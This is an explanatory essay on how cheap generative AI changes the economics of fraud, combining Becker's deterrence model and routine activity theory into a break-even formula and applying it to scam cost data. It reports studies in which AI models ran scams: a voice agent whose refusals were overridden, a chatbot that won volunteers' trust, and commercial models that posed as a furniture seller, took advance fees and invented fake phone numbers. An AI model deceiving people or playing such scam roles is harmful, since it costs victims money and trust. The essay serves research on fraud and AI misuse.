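# How cheap generative AI changes the economics of fraud and where fraud moves when it is blocked

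## What decides how much fraud there is?

Fraud is taking money or property by deception. For most of its history it needed a lot of labour, because someone had to write the letter, know the victim's language, keep the conversation going and sound like the person they claimed to be. Generative AI (software that produces text, speech, images or video on request, including chatbots and voice cloning) now does much of that work for very little money. Whether that brings more fraud, larger losses or just different victims depends on what limited fraud before, and there are two theories of what did. Economists treat an offence as a choice people make when it benefits them more than the alternatives. Criminologists who study opportunity say an offence happens when an offender meets a target with nobody around to interfere. Together, the two theories give a short formula for the profit on a single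 scam attempt.

### Who makes the payment

Banks sort payment fraud by who made the payment. In authorised fraud, the victim is deceived into making it. In an investment scam, a typical case, someone answers an advertisement for a trading scheme, talks to a friendly adviser for some weeks, and then transfers savings to an account that the fraudster controls. In Britain, authorised fraud by bank transfer is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud, which the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) describes as tricking someone into paying a fraudster who poses as a genuine payee. In unauthorised fraud, someone else makes the payment without the account holder's consent, as when a thief buys a phone online with stolen card details.

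The two look very different in the figures. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, has 248,070 cases of authorised fraud in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, against 3,814,128 cases of unauthorised fraud and losses of £703.4 million. That works out at about £2,320 a case for the first and £184 for the second. Authorised fraud was 6% of the cases and 45% of the money. (A case is one account or card, so a person with two stolen cards counts twice.)

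The line between authorised and unauthorised fraud is not always clear. Fraudsters persuade people to read out the one-time passcodes that banks send to confirm a purchase, then use the codes themselves. UK Finance counts this as unauthorised fraud, although it depends mostly on persuasion. Open Banking Limited, which oversees Britain's open banking system, reports anecdotal feedback from banks that newer scams increasingly blur the line (*Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026*, 2026). Cheaper persuasion could therefore increase both kinds of fraud. Authorised fraud is more exposed because it relies entirely on persuasion. It also gets past identity checks such as passwords and fingerprints, which stop a thief posing as the customer, because the real customer makes the payment and passes the check.

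### Becker's offender

The economic theory goes back to a 1968 article by Gary Becker of the University of Chicago, which a volume of essays reprinted six years later. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility from it exceeds the utility available from spending the same time and resources on something else. Utility is the economist's word for how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. The expected utility of an offence is

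pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence (with any thrill counted in at its money value), and f is the punishment, also converted into money. A prison term, for example, costs the offender the earnings lost plus whatever the offender would pay to avoid the loss of freedom. With probability p the offender ends up with Y − f, and otherwise keeps the whole of Y.

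A rise in p or f makes the offence less attractive. Higher lawful wages do too, even if policing stays the same, because they improve the alternative.

Whether p or f matters more is less obvious, and it turns on the offender's attitude to risk. Suppose an offence brings in £10,000. One police force convicts one offender in ten, and the punishment is equivalent to losing £5,000. Another convicts one in twenty, and the punishment is equivalent to losing £10,000. The expected penalty is £500 in both places, so an offender who cares only about averages finds them equally off-putting. An offender who dislikes risk has more to fear from the second force, which can wipe out the whole gain. A gambler would rather face the second, with its 95% chance of keeping everything. In Becker's terms, a 1% rise in p deters more than a 1% rise in f when

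[U(Y) − U(Y − f)]/f > U′(Y − f)

and that holds when the utility curve bends upwards, which is the mathematical form of a taste for risk. (U′ is the slope of the curve: the value of one more pound.)

Judges had long believed that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Becker reasoned that if they were right, offenders on balance like risk, at least over the range of punishments they actually face. It would also follow that crime, at the margin, brings in less on average than legal work, because people who like risk will accept a lower average income to take it.

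There are also more practical explanations for why certainty deters more than severity. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin accepts this claim, but only for the certainty of being caught. Arrest alone can make a person lose friends, a job and a reputation, whatever the court does afterwards. Each extra year on an already long sentence also seems to add very little deterrence. In Florida, offending hardly fell when people turned 18 and faced the heavier penalties of the adult courts. But in a randomised trial, the near certainty of a short jail term got people to pay their unpaid court fines. Severity also does little because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, according to the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs.

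If a fraudster is in another country and never meets the victim, the probability of punishment, p, may be close to zero, and doubling the sentence would then barely raise the expected punishment.

### The meeting

Becker's model starts with an offender who already has an opportunity in view, and it explains less about where opportunities come from. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson took up that question in a 1979 article. They wanted to explain why American crime rates rose steeply in the decades after the Second World War while the country was getting richer, which is hard to reconcile with the view that poverty is the main cause of crime.

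Their answer became known as routine activity theory. A crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and no capable guardian, all in one place at one time. A capable guardian is any person, firm or device whose presence makes the crime less likely, such as a neighbour at the window. Daily habits determine how often these conditions coincide, and American habits had changed. More women went out to work, so more homes stood empty during the day. Households also bought televisions and other electronic goods that were light enough to carry off and easy to sell. Burglary could therefore rise even if no more people were inclined to commit it.

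In fraud, the target is a person with savings and a phone, and the guardian might be a bank's fraud check, a spam filter, or a daughter who happens to be in the room. The idea that offender and target must meet is harder to apply, because an online fraudster may never be anywhere near the victim.

Yar (2005), in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, argues that it is hard to say what "the same place at the same time" means online, because there is no distance between places, sites appear and vanish, and people come and go on no common timetable. Yar concludes that the core concepts of routine activity theory carry over to a significant degree, but that the theory as a whole does not transfer intact.

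Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020) reply in *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime* that the theory requires offender and target to converge, and that physical proximity is only one way for this to happen. A victim still has to open the phishing email (a message that poses as a trusted sender to extract personal data), just as a thief still has to reach what they want to steal. The paper calls the sites and inboxes where this happens "cyber places". The two sides don't have to be there at the same time. A fraudster can post a fake advertisement on Monday that someone answers on Thursday. On this view, the internet makes convergence more likely because nobody has to travel and one act can keep catching people for weeks.

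This reply seems right for fraud, since a message or a phone call is plainly a kind of meeting. But the evidence for the theory's individual parts is patchy. In *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, Leukfeldt and Yar (2016) studied 9,161 people and six types of cybercrime, and found that visibility clearly affected who became a victim. Accessibility and personal guardianship gave mixed results, and the target's value and technical protection made little difference. The finding on value seems to count against the theory, since a thief should prefer rich targets. One possible explanation is that an offender who can contact everybody at almost no cost has no reason to choose.

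Yar's article, reprinted in Wall's collection *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace* (2017), follows other writers on cybercrime in calling networked communication a "force multiplier", because it lets one person reach thousands at once. This bears directly on AI because one person could already email thousands of people in 2005 but could not hold thousands of separate conversations.

### The profit on one attempt

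The two theories can be combined to calculate what a single attempt earns. Suppose first that the fraudster cares only about averages. Becker's expression then becomes Y − pf, income minus expected penalty. In a scam, income is uncertain because most people do not pay. The average income from an attempt is q × k × V, where q is the conversion rate (the share of people worked on who end up paying), V is the amount one victim pays, and k is the fraction the fraudster keeps after moving and laundering the money.

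Against this stand two costs. The first, c, is what it costs to contact and work on one person, whether or not that person pays. It includes the working time of whoever does the talking, priced at what that time could earn elsewhere, which is how the lawful alternative in Becker's model gets into the formula. Becker later stressed that thieves spend real resources, including their own time in planning, and that a rational one would spend up to the amount stolen. The second cost, R, is the expected penalty per attempt, Becker's p times f. So:

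profit per attempt = qkV − c − R

An attempt is worth making when this is above zero. Setting it equal to zero and solving for q gives the break-even conversion rate:

q* = (c + R)/(kV)

Suppose V is £2,300, close to the British average for authorised fraud. The other figures are invented: the fraudster keeps half, an attempt costs £2, and the expected penalty is 30p. Then q* is 2.30/1,150, or one person in 500. If c drops to 20p, q* falls to 0.50/1,150, or one person in 2,300. At the lower cost, it becomes profitable to target large groups of people who were not worth targeting before.

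Although c fell tenfold, q* fell less than fivefold because R did not change. Even if c went to zero, the fraudster in this example would still need one payer in about 3,800 attempts. A fixed cost added to each attempt therefore raises q* by a larger proportion when c is low. Adding 50p to R raises q* by about a fifth in the expensive case and doubles it in the cheap one. By contrast, halving k, which is in the denominator, doubles q* whatever the other costs are.

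| Term | Where the theories place it | What generative AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| c, cost per attempt | Becker: the time and money an offender gives up | Writing, translating and conversing take less paid labour |
| q, conversion rate | Routine activity: how reachable and persuadable the target is, and whether a guardian steps in | Better imitation raises it; a warier public lowers it |
| V, takings per victim | Routine activity: the value of the target | Longer, more personal conversations may draw out larger sums |
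| k, share kept | Routine activity: guardians on the payment side, such as a bank that freezes an account | Forged identities may help to open accounts |
| R, expected penalty | Becker: probability times severity | Fewer accomplices who could inform; new evidence if AI firms keep records |

The entry for c has the most obvious case behind it, although which parts of a scam's budget shrink is an empirical question. The entry for k is the least obvious. Turning a victim's payment into money that the fraudster can safely use (cash-out) usually takes mule accounts, which are accounts, often in other people's names, that receive stolen money and pass it on. A chatbot does not supply those. But BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection to banks and so have a commercial interest in the threat, write in a foreword to the UK Finance report that criminals already use deepfakes and synthetic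 identities to get past the checks at account opening. If so, AI may affect k as well.

The formula assumes that fraudsters are indifferent to risk. This is reasonable for c and qkV, because luck evens out over thousands of small attempts. It is much less reasonable for R, because an arrest is a rare event that can end the whole business, and further attempts don't average it out. The formula also treats q as fixed, but the conversion rate will surely fall as more fraudsters target the same people.

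Nobody can look up all the values, either. UK Finance records a case only when somebody loses money, so its data on authorised fraud leave out failed attempts. Dividing losses by cases gives a rough V, but the other four terms have to come from other sources.

### Do fraudsters do sums?

Many criminologists doubt that offenders make this kind of calculation. Becker anticipated the objection and said his approach doesn't require perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation", only that people offend less, on the whole, when offending gets worse for them. The evidence for even this modest claim is mixed. Nagin describes a survey of young American men who, on reaching the age for adult courts, raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but showed no convincing sign of offending less. On the other hand, Californians with two "strikes" on their record,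 who faced a very long sentence for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one strike.

Mass fraud fits the model better than car theft does. A teenager steals a car once in a while, on impulse, whereas a scam operation makes the same attempt thousands of times, sees its takings every week and drops the scripts that lose money. The people running it don't need to have heard of q*, because operations that stay below it for long enough go broke, and the survivors look as though they had calculated it.

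Research on hacking supports this. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a technical report from Microsoft, notes that most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though their defences are poor. Its explanation is that a large-scale attack has to be profitable in expectation. Knowing the name of someone's dog may open the odd bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, built a cost model of mass attackers and tested it on two million attack signatures. As the model predicted, attackers mostly exploited a single weakness in each version of a program, kept to the easy ones and were slow to take up new ones. The finding applies to scammers only by analogy, because a hacker's main expense is code and a scammer's is conversation. Still, it suggests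 that high costs have protected many people who have no other protection, and the worry is that AI removes those costs.

The formula does not describe everyone who takes part in fraud. Some scams are run from compounds, guarded sites where trafficking victims type the messages. These workers don't weigh gains against costs as Becker assumes. The operator does, and for the operator c is the cost of holding and feeding them.

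The other long-standing criticism is that neither theory explains why anyone wants to steal. Cohen and Felson said that they "take criminal inclination as given". Becker went further and argued that some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation does. Defenders of routine activity theory answer that poverty or upbringing may well incite people to crime, but that a burglary also requires something to steal and nobody watching.

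Leaving character and upbringing to other theories is reasonable when the question is about a sudden change in the price of a tool, because they change little in three years, while the cost of a fluent message has fallen. This approach is weaker when the cheap tool brings in new people, such as someone who was always inclined to commit fraud but lacked the English. Routine activity theory explains little about these people. Becker's model can treat their poor English as a cost that used to keep them out, but it gives no way to estimate how many of them there are.

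Becker also noticed that the decision to commit one offence depends on the risks and penalties attached to competing ones, so a crackdown on one makes others relatively more attractive. Criminologists call it displacement when a preventive measure moves crime to another place, time, target, method, offence or offender. The opposite is diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls where nobody applied the measure. Under the formula, displacement can be partial, because a fraudster shut out of one scam will turn to the next best only if that one still clears its own break-even rate, and for some it won't. AI makes attempts cheaper, which lowers the break-even rate for every scam, so more of the alternatives are worth trying.

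## Which costs of running a scam does generative AI cut?

How much generative AI cuts the cost per attempt depends on what fraudsters spend their money on. It can clearly talk to victims, but fraudsters also have to find those victims, appear genuine, collect and launder the money, and stay out of prison. If those tasks cost a lot, a nearly free chatbot saves less than it seems to.

| Stage | What the fraudster pays for | What generative AI does to the cost |
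|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Advertisements and marketers' fees | Slightly cheaper |
| First contact | Messages, calls, staff who know the language | Slightly cheaper by text; much cheaper by phone or in a foreign language |
| Conversation | Hours or months of staff time | Much cheaper |
| Proving a false identity | Faces, voices, documents, online profiles | Much cheaper for faces and voices; little change for profiles |
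| Taking payment | Payment firms and mule accounts | No cheaper |
| Cash-out | Launderers' fees | No cheaper |
| Avoiding arrest | Vetting of staff, protection, guarded sites | Slightly cheaper |

In the profit formula, the costs up to and including the false identity fall mostly under c, the cost per attempt. Payment and cash-out reduce k, the share the fraudster keeps. Spending to avoid arrest lowers R, the expected penalty.

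### Finding people and making contact

The fullest accounts of a scam's budget come from internal files leaked to Swedish television and examined by more than 30 news organisations. The files came from two groups of call centres that sold fake investments, one run from Israel and several European countries and the other from Georgia. The call centres got most of their victims from affiliate marketers, firms that place online advertisements and earn a fee for each customer they deliver.

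Qurium (2025), a Swedish foundation that does technical investigations for independent media, analysed the marketing records. The Israeli-European group paid marketers at least $11 million in twelve months. The fee was roughly $1,000 for each person who made a first deposit, but varied with the country's wealth (for example, $1,350 for a Canadian and $1,250 for a Spaniard). Only 7% of the people who signed up made a deposit, so the fee comes to about $70 per sign-up. The first deposit was $250, which left the call centre with a loss of about $750 on each new victim unless its agents could persuade that person to pay much more.

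The call centres spent at least 10% of everything they stole on marketing, and the group's South African arm may have spent a far larger share. amaBhungane, a South African investigative newsroom, traced $7.5 million from that arm to a company that pays marketers, while the arm took in about $12 million in deposits. The newsroom suspects that the arm was paying for the whole syndicate's advertising, or that some of the money went to something else.

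AI makes the advertisements cheaper to produce. *ScamGPT*, by Swartz, Marwick and Larson, describes deepfakes (faked footage of real people) from 2023 in which Elon Musk seemed to promote a trading platform. The videos drew tens of thousands of views. But a marketer's fee also has to cover the advertising space, and AI doesn't increase the supply of that. If cheap videos bring in more advertisers, the price of the space could rise. So the saving at this stage is probably slight.

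Some scammers write to strangers directly instead of advertising. Sending a text or an email cost almost nothing before AI, so AI saves little there, but it lets scammers write in more languages and tailor each message to its reader. Phone calls, however, needed a person on the line for the whole call until recently.

### The conversation

Human conversation is slow and expensive. Qurium's *The Milking*, a second study of the leak, describes how the call centres divided the work. A junior agent phoned each new sign-up, sometimes within minutes, and helped with the first deposit. A "trading expert" then took over and stayed in touch with many victims for six months or more. A senior colleague, the "whisperer", listened to new recruits' calls and told them what to say, so some calls took two people's time.

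Fang, Bowman and Kang first showed that software could do the work of a scam call in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024). They connected GPT-4o, a voice-capable OpenAI model, to a web browser and gave it instructions for five common scams. A researcher played a trusting victim. The agent asked for the password and the security code, logged in to the real website and, in the bank scam, transferred the money. It tried each scam five times and succeeded in 36% of attempts, with rates ranging from 20% for a bank transfer to 60% for a Gmail login. A successful call cost less than 75 cents on average. The bank transfer cost $2.51, mostly because the agent had to process the text of a complicated website.

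Those prices exclude failed calls. If a failed call cost as much as a successful one, each success cost about $1.80. More importantly, the "victim" was always going to cooperate, so the study showed that AI could carry out the steps of a scam but not that it could persuade a doubtful person to go along with them.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI can win someone's trust in romance-baiting, a scam in which a fake friend or lover spends weeks gaining a person's confidence and then steers them into a fraudulent cryptocurrency investment. The study draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The study also mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of staff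 either made first contact or kept up the friendship, working from scripts and playbooks. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, ran the technology or managed everyone else.

All 34 insiders the team interviewed from late 2024 onwards said ChatGPT was in daily use. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and got back a draft reply, or a translation into Arabic, Spanish or Cantonese. Some operations were testing whether one worker could use AI to keep several chats going at once. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. One reason, according to the insiders, was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to the models. Another was that workers always handed the victim over to a senior specialist when it was time to take the money, because a slip at that point could waste weeks of preparation.

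Gressel and colleagues then had 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was software built on two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other was a person from the university with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The volunteers trusted the AI partner more (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would turn up less than 1% of the time if there were no real difference). On the last day, each partner asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (about four).

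This is a small study, and the gap may be partly due to its design. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, with different excuses, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. Ten of the 32 people who started dropped out. The human partners were not experienced scammers, and installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The volunteers also had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the test can't show whether a stranger would have replied at all. AI can still cut the cost of a scam without beating a human scammer, as long as it comes close for much less money.

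### Squire's marketplace experiment

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) reports an experiment from November 2026 on how much generative AI cuts the cost of running a scam. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, chose a scam that takes very little from each person. The scammer advertises free patio furniture online and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, or $35 now and $35 later if the buyer hesitates. The furniture never arrives. A scam like this is hard to make profitable if a person has to type every message.

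Ten off-the-shelf models played the seller. Their instructions were plain, never used the word "scam" and made no attempt to get round safeguards. The same model also played the buyer, in four versions:

| Buyer | What it wanted before paying | Share that paid in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | An account to send the money to | 89% |
| Progressive | Delivery within a day or two, on terms that did not keep changing | 87% |
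| Cautious | Some reassurance, such as paying half now and half on delivery | 92% |
| Guarded | Signs of a real person it could find again | 21% |

Each model played 30 conversations with each buyer, 1,200 in all, and the buyer paid in advance in 737 (61%). The typical successful sale took three turns. The percentages in the table leave out conversations in which the seller refused to take part or broke off to warn the buyer. The cautious buyer was no safer than the credulous one because an offer to split the payment reassured it, even though it would still lose half the money. The guarded buyer paid much less often, but some sellers persuaded it by inventing a name and a phone number. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave the guarded buyer a made-up number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

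Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. A real scammer would pay only for the seller's side. The four cheapest models cost less than half a cent per payment. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, cost about 13 cents per payment because its buyers rarely paid.

DeepSeek got the money in 104 of 120 conversations, GLM in 102 and Kimi in 99, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused all 120 times. Opus usually stayed in the role but agreed to payment on delivery, and it took money in advance in only 25 conversations. Meta's Muse stopped to warn the buyer in 55. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Sonnet took money from the three easier buyers and let the guarded one pay on delivery. In 472 conversations, the reasoning or messages of the model playing the seller described the arrangement as a possible scam, but the buyer still paid in 133 of them.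 Because fraudsters can choose which model to use, the most willing models matter more to their costs than the average across all ten.

The payment rates can't be applied to people, because the buyers were models whose instructions made them persuadable and who knew they were in a simulation. The same model played buyer and seller, so a high payment rate could reflect a skilful seller or a gullible buyer. Squire also tested only one scam, at one price, in English, and left out the steps of getting a marketplace account, keeping a listing up despite moderation and moving the money.

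The cost figures should be more reliable. Averaged over the ten models, a conversation cost about 1.5 cents for both sides together. If only one real buyer in 500 paid, instead of three in five, the chats would cost $7.50 per payment, still far less than the $35 the buyer sends. Real people would also take longer to convince than a model that gives in after three turns, but the conversations would have to be several times longer before their cost reached $35.

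In their 2024 voice-agent study, Fang and colleagues had to override GPT-4o's refusals to handle passwords, whereas eight of Squire's ten models played the seller in almost every conversation when simply asked. The cost per success fell from about 75 cents to 2.5 cents, but the comparison is rough because voice costs more than text and Squire's sellers did not have to operate a bank's website. The 2024 study did not test persuasion, which has since had at least a small test on real people. No real victim lost money in any of these experiments, so AI's conversion rate against strangers remains a guess.

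### Proving a false identity

Guarded buyers wanted proof that they were dealing with a real person, and faking that proof used to take skill. According to Swartz and colleagues, a short recording of someone's voice is now enough to clone it. Fraudsters use clones for "virtual kidnappings", in which a relative seems to be on the phone, held at gunpoint. One family lost $750 to such a call. The small sum suggests that even an elaborate deception now costs little.

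In the best-known case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (about US$25 million) in 15 transfers. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at HK$25 million, but this seems to be a currency error, since the headline of the news story it cites says $25 million. The paper cites a Europol report that criminals are willing to pay $16,000 for custom deepfakes. Even at that price, the deepfakes would have cost less than a thousandth of the amount stolen from Arup.

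Fakes don't have to be perfect to fool people. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites a review of earlier studies in which people correctly told deepfakes from real footage about 55.5% of the time, barely better than chance. In the scam compounds, brief video calls with a swapped face were already routine, and the call centres in the leak made fake passports for their agents, some with AI-generated photos.

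AI does less to cut the cost of the other things a false identity needs. Workers in the compounds set up social media and dating profiles with identity documents bought for $70 to $100 each. A copy of a fake investment website, including its source code, cost a little over $200. Better software could lower that price, but the website was never a large expense.

### Payment, cash-out and arrest

Fraudsters need somewhere to receive victims' money. The call centres in the leak used more than 200 payment methods, many of them short-lived. In 2023 the payment firm serving SkyMT, one of the call centres' South African trading platforms, grew worried about fraud complaints and held back deposits. SkyMT began sending customers to a scrap-metal company's bank accounts, which two banks soon closed. By the end of the year SkyMT had collapsed, very possibly because it had lost its payment services,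 according to amaBhungane.

A chatbot wouldn't have saved the scam, because too few firms and banks were willing to take the money. AI can do some of the work when the fraud is unauthorised. In 2024, a voice agent logged in to a bank account and made the transfer itself, but a fraudster using one would still need somewhere to send the money.

Cash-out is similar. *The business of exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) uses the term "gateway companies" for intermediaries that connect scam operations with launderers. The NZ Herald reports that launderers set their fees by the type of crime and charge more for the proceeds of impersonating officials, because those victims are more likely to call the police or their bank. Fees also vary by location, and in China they can reach 60% following a crackdown that began in 2020. At that rate, a fraudster keeps £920 of a £2,300 payment, even if AI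 handled the conversation with the victim at little cost. Controls that make laundering harder therefore remain effective when AI makes conversation cheaper.

Arrest is already unlikely. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting are ever caught. Fraudsters still spend money to avoid arrest, and much of the risk comes from their own staff. Applicants to the leaked call centres had to take a lie-detector test to show that they had no links to the police, and headquarters had an examiner on its payroll. JAMnews' *Georgian scam call centres* reports that prosecutors in Georgia accuse a former head of the State Security Service of protecting the call centres.

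Syndicates don't need to give software lie-detector tests, and an operation without a building full of workers is harder to raid. Gressel's team lists this among the reasons for syndicates to automate. The benefit is limited, because police can still find the bosses, the money and the launderers.

### Why the savings have a ceiling

The stages that AI barely touches limit how far the total can fall. Let s be the share of total cost that goes on conversation, and suppose AI makes conversation m times cheaper. The rest of the cost, 1 − s, stays as it was. So the share of the old cost that remains is

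(1 − s) + s/m

If conversation makes up half the cost of a scam and becomes 50 times cheaper, the scam still costs 0.5 + 0.5/50, or 51%, of what it did before. If conversation became a million times cheaper, the scam would still cost just over 50%. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part.

| Share of cost that is conversation (s) | Cost left if conversation is 10 times cheaper | 50 times cheaper | Free |
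|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 12% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 2% | 0% |

For AI to cut the total cost of a scam by 90%, conversation's share of that cost, s, has to be at least 0.9, because AI doesn't reduce the rest. A share of 0.9 is enough only if conversation becomes free. If conversation becomes 50 times cheaper, s has to be about 0.92, and if it becomes 10 times cheaper, conversation has to be the entire cost.

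In the earlier example, an attempt costs £2 and breaks even if one person in 500 falls for it. If half of the £2 is conversation and AI makes that half 50 times cheaper, the attempt costs £1.02 and the break-even rate falls to about one in 870. A tenfold fall in the whole cost would lower the rate much further, to one in 2,300.

The value of s in a real scam is hard to find out. The 87% from the Myanmar compound is a share of staff. The share of cost is probably lower, because specialists and managers presumably cost more than captives do and a compound also pays for buildings and guards. We can't assume that m is large either. If the insiders were right that trafficked workers cost less than the models, m was below 1 and full automation would have raised costs. With s at 0.87 and AI 25% more expensive than the workers, the total would rise by 22%. But the insiders were interviewed in 2024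 and 2025, and Squire's cheapest models can now hold a short chat for a fraction of a cent. A romance scam that goes on for weeks takes far more computing, so the saving there is less certain.

Salaries made up almost a third of the roughly $17 million paid out by the call-centre syndicate's headquarters, but that figure covers central staff and may leave out the agents on the phones. The Georgian group employed 85 people and took more than $35 million from 2022 to 2025, or over $400,000 per employee. Unless wages were very high, replacing them with AI would have added little to its profits.

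Savings can exceed the ceiling if AI is also more persuasive. The formula covers the cost of an attempt, but the fraudster cares about the cost per paying victim, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the conversion rate. A higher conversion rate spreads advertising and the other costs AI can't cut over more paying victims. In the example where 51% of the cost remains, doubling the conversion rate would bring the cost per paying victim down to about 26% of what it was. The app test is weak evidence of a gain that size, because it rests on about ten people against four.

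Generative AI should cut costs most for scams that take little from each person and spend most of their budget on talking to victims, such as the $70 delivery fee. Many of these were barely worth running with human labour, but a few cents of computing could make them profitable, as long as the fraudster can keep a marketplace account open and has somewhere to send the money.

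## How does a fall in cost change the amount of fraud?

"More fraud" can mean more attempts, more victims or more money lost, and these can change by different amounts. If fraudsters target N people and a share q of them lose V each, there are qN victims and losses of qNV. Suppose fraudsters make ten times as many attempts and the conversion rate falls to a tenth. People get far more scam messages, but the number of victims stays the same. Or suppose 1,000 people a year lose £2,300 each, and a new kind of cheap scam takes £50 each from another 1,000. The number of victims doubles, while losses rise by about 2%.

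Failed attempts do harm too. Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio judged in their 2008 phishing study, *A Profitless Endeavor*, that the damage to people's trust in email and online shopping mattered more than the stolen money.

### The break-even rate of a $70 scam

Squire's experiment used an offer of free furniture with a $70 delivery fee. The other figures here are illustrative. If the fraudster keeps half of each payment (k = 0.5) and runs no risk of punishment (R = 0), each victim is worth $35. If a person types the messages and a conversation costs $1, the break-even conversion rate is 1/35, or 2.9%. If software types them for 2 cents per conversation, the rate falls to 0.02/35, or 0.057%.

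| Cost per attempt (c) | Expected penalty (R) | Break-even rate (q*) | One payer needed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0 | 2.9% | 35 people |
| $0.02 | 0 | 0.057% | 1,750 people |
| $1.00 | $0.10 | 3.1% | 32 people |
| $0.02 | $0.10 | 0.34% | 292 people |
| 0 | $0.10 | 0.29% | 350 people |

As in the earlier British example, a fixed cost matters more when conversation is cheap. The extra 10 cents raises the break-even rate sixfold when a conversation costs 2 cents, and keeps it at 0.29% or higher even if conversation is free. A $5 marketplace account that the site closes after 50 conversations also adds 10 cents per conversation, so it has the same effect as a penalty of that size.

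Squire points out that a scam like this can also be profitable if the conversations are mostly with people who will pay, or if each victim pays a lot. If each conversation costs $1 and the fee is $70, the fraudster has to talk only to good prospects. At 2 cents a conversation, the fraudster can talk to almost anyone who replies.

Cheap conversation also weakens defences that waste the fraudster's time, such as scambaiting, in which software poses as a victim and keeps the fraudster talking. In a simulation in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), a scammer paid for every turn of conversation, and average earnings turned negative once somewhere between 55% and 60% of contacts were decoys. The exact threshold depends on the simulation's payoffs. But if the break-even point is 57% at one price, the formula gives about 99% when conversation costs a fiftieth as much.

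### More fraudsters, same victims

So far the conversion rate has been something a fraudster either beats or doesn't. In reality it falls as attempts increase. Several fraudsters reach the same person, who can lose the same savings only once. People who have seen the trick before ignore it, and filters learn to recognise it. This is saturation, and a simple way to write it is

q = A/N^b

where N is the total number of attempts by all fraudsters, A measures how well the scam works on the public, and b is how quickly success falls as attempts rise. If b is 0.8, doubling the number of attempts cuts the conversion rate by 43%, so the number of victims rises by only 15%.

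Now let fraudsters keep adding attempts for as long as an attempt pays. They stop when q has fallen to q*, which gives

N = (A/q*)^(1/b)

If q* falls by a factor of m, attempts rise by a factor of m^(1/b). The number of victims is q*N, so it rises by a factor of m^(1/b − 1). In the furniture example with no penalty, q* falls by a factor of 50. If b is 0.8, attempts then rise by a factor of about 133 and victims by a factor of about 2.7.

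Suppose a million attempts a year produced about 28,600 victims and losses of $2 million when a conversation cost $1. At 2 cents, there would be 133 million attempts, 76,000 victims and losses of $5.3 million. The fraudsters' total spending on conversations would rise from $1 million to $2.7 million, even though each conversation would cost a fiftieth as much. In both cases, this spending equals their half of the takings, so on average they make no profit beyond what their time would have earned elsewhere.

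Everything depends on b:

| b | Attempts after q* falls fiftyfold | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,500 times as many | 50 times as many |
| 0.8 | 133 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 50 times | no change |
| 1.2 | 26 times | about half as many |

When b is close to zero, fraudsters barely reduce each other's success, so victims and losses grow almost in proportion to attempts. That can't last long, because the fraudsters would run out of people to contact. When b is 1, extra attempts only take victims from other attempts, so total losses don't grow. Above 1, extra attempts make the public so wary that total losses fall.

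The value of 0.8 is assumed for the example and isn't based on any measurement. The model also treats all scams as one market and holds V constant. Still, it has two implications that don't depend on the exact figure. The first is that a floor on costs limits the increase in fraud. With the 10-cent penalty included, q* falls about ninefold instead of fiftyfold, and with b at 0.8 the number of victims rises by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.7.

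Second, persuasion matters more than cost in a saturated market. Doubling A, the scam's power to convince, multiplies victims by 2^(1/b). With b at 0.8, that is 2.4 times, nearly as much as the increase from the fiftyfold fall in cost. With b at 1, doubling A still doubles the number of victims, while cheaper attempts add none. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI is more persuasive than a human scammer, and the best evidence so far is the small test in which volunteers installed a harmless app.

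### Phishing as an overfished sea

Herley and Florêncio adapted the argument that cheaper fraud can mean less stolen money from the economist Gordon's explanation of why fishermen stay poor although the sea is rich. A single owner would limit fishing to keep the stock healthy. Because nobody owns the fish, independent fishermen keep coming as long as the average trip is profitable, and the stock shrinks. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons.

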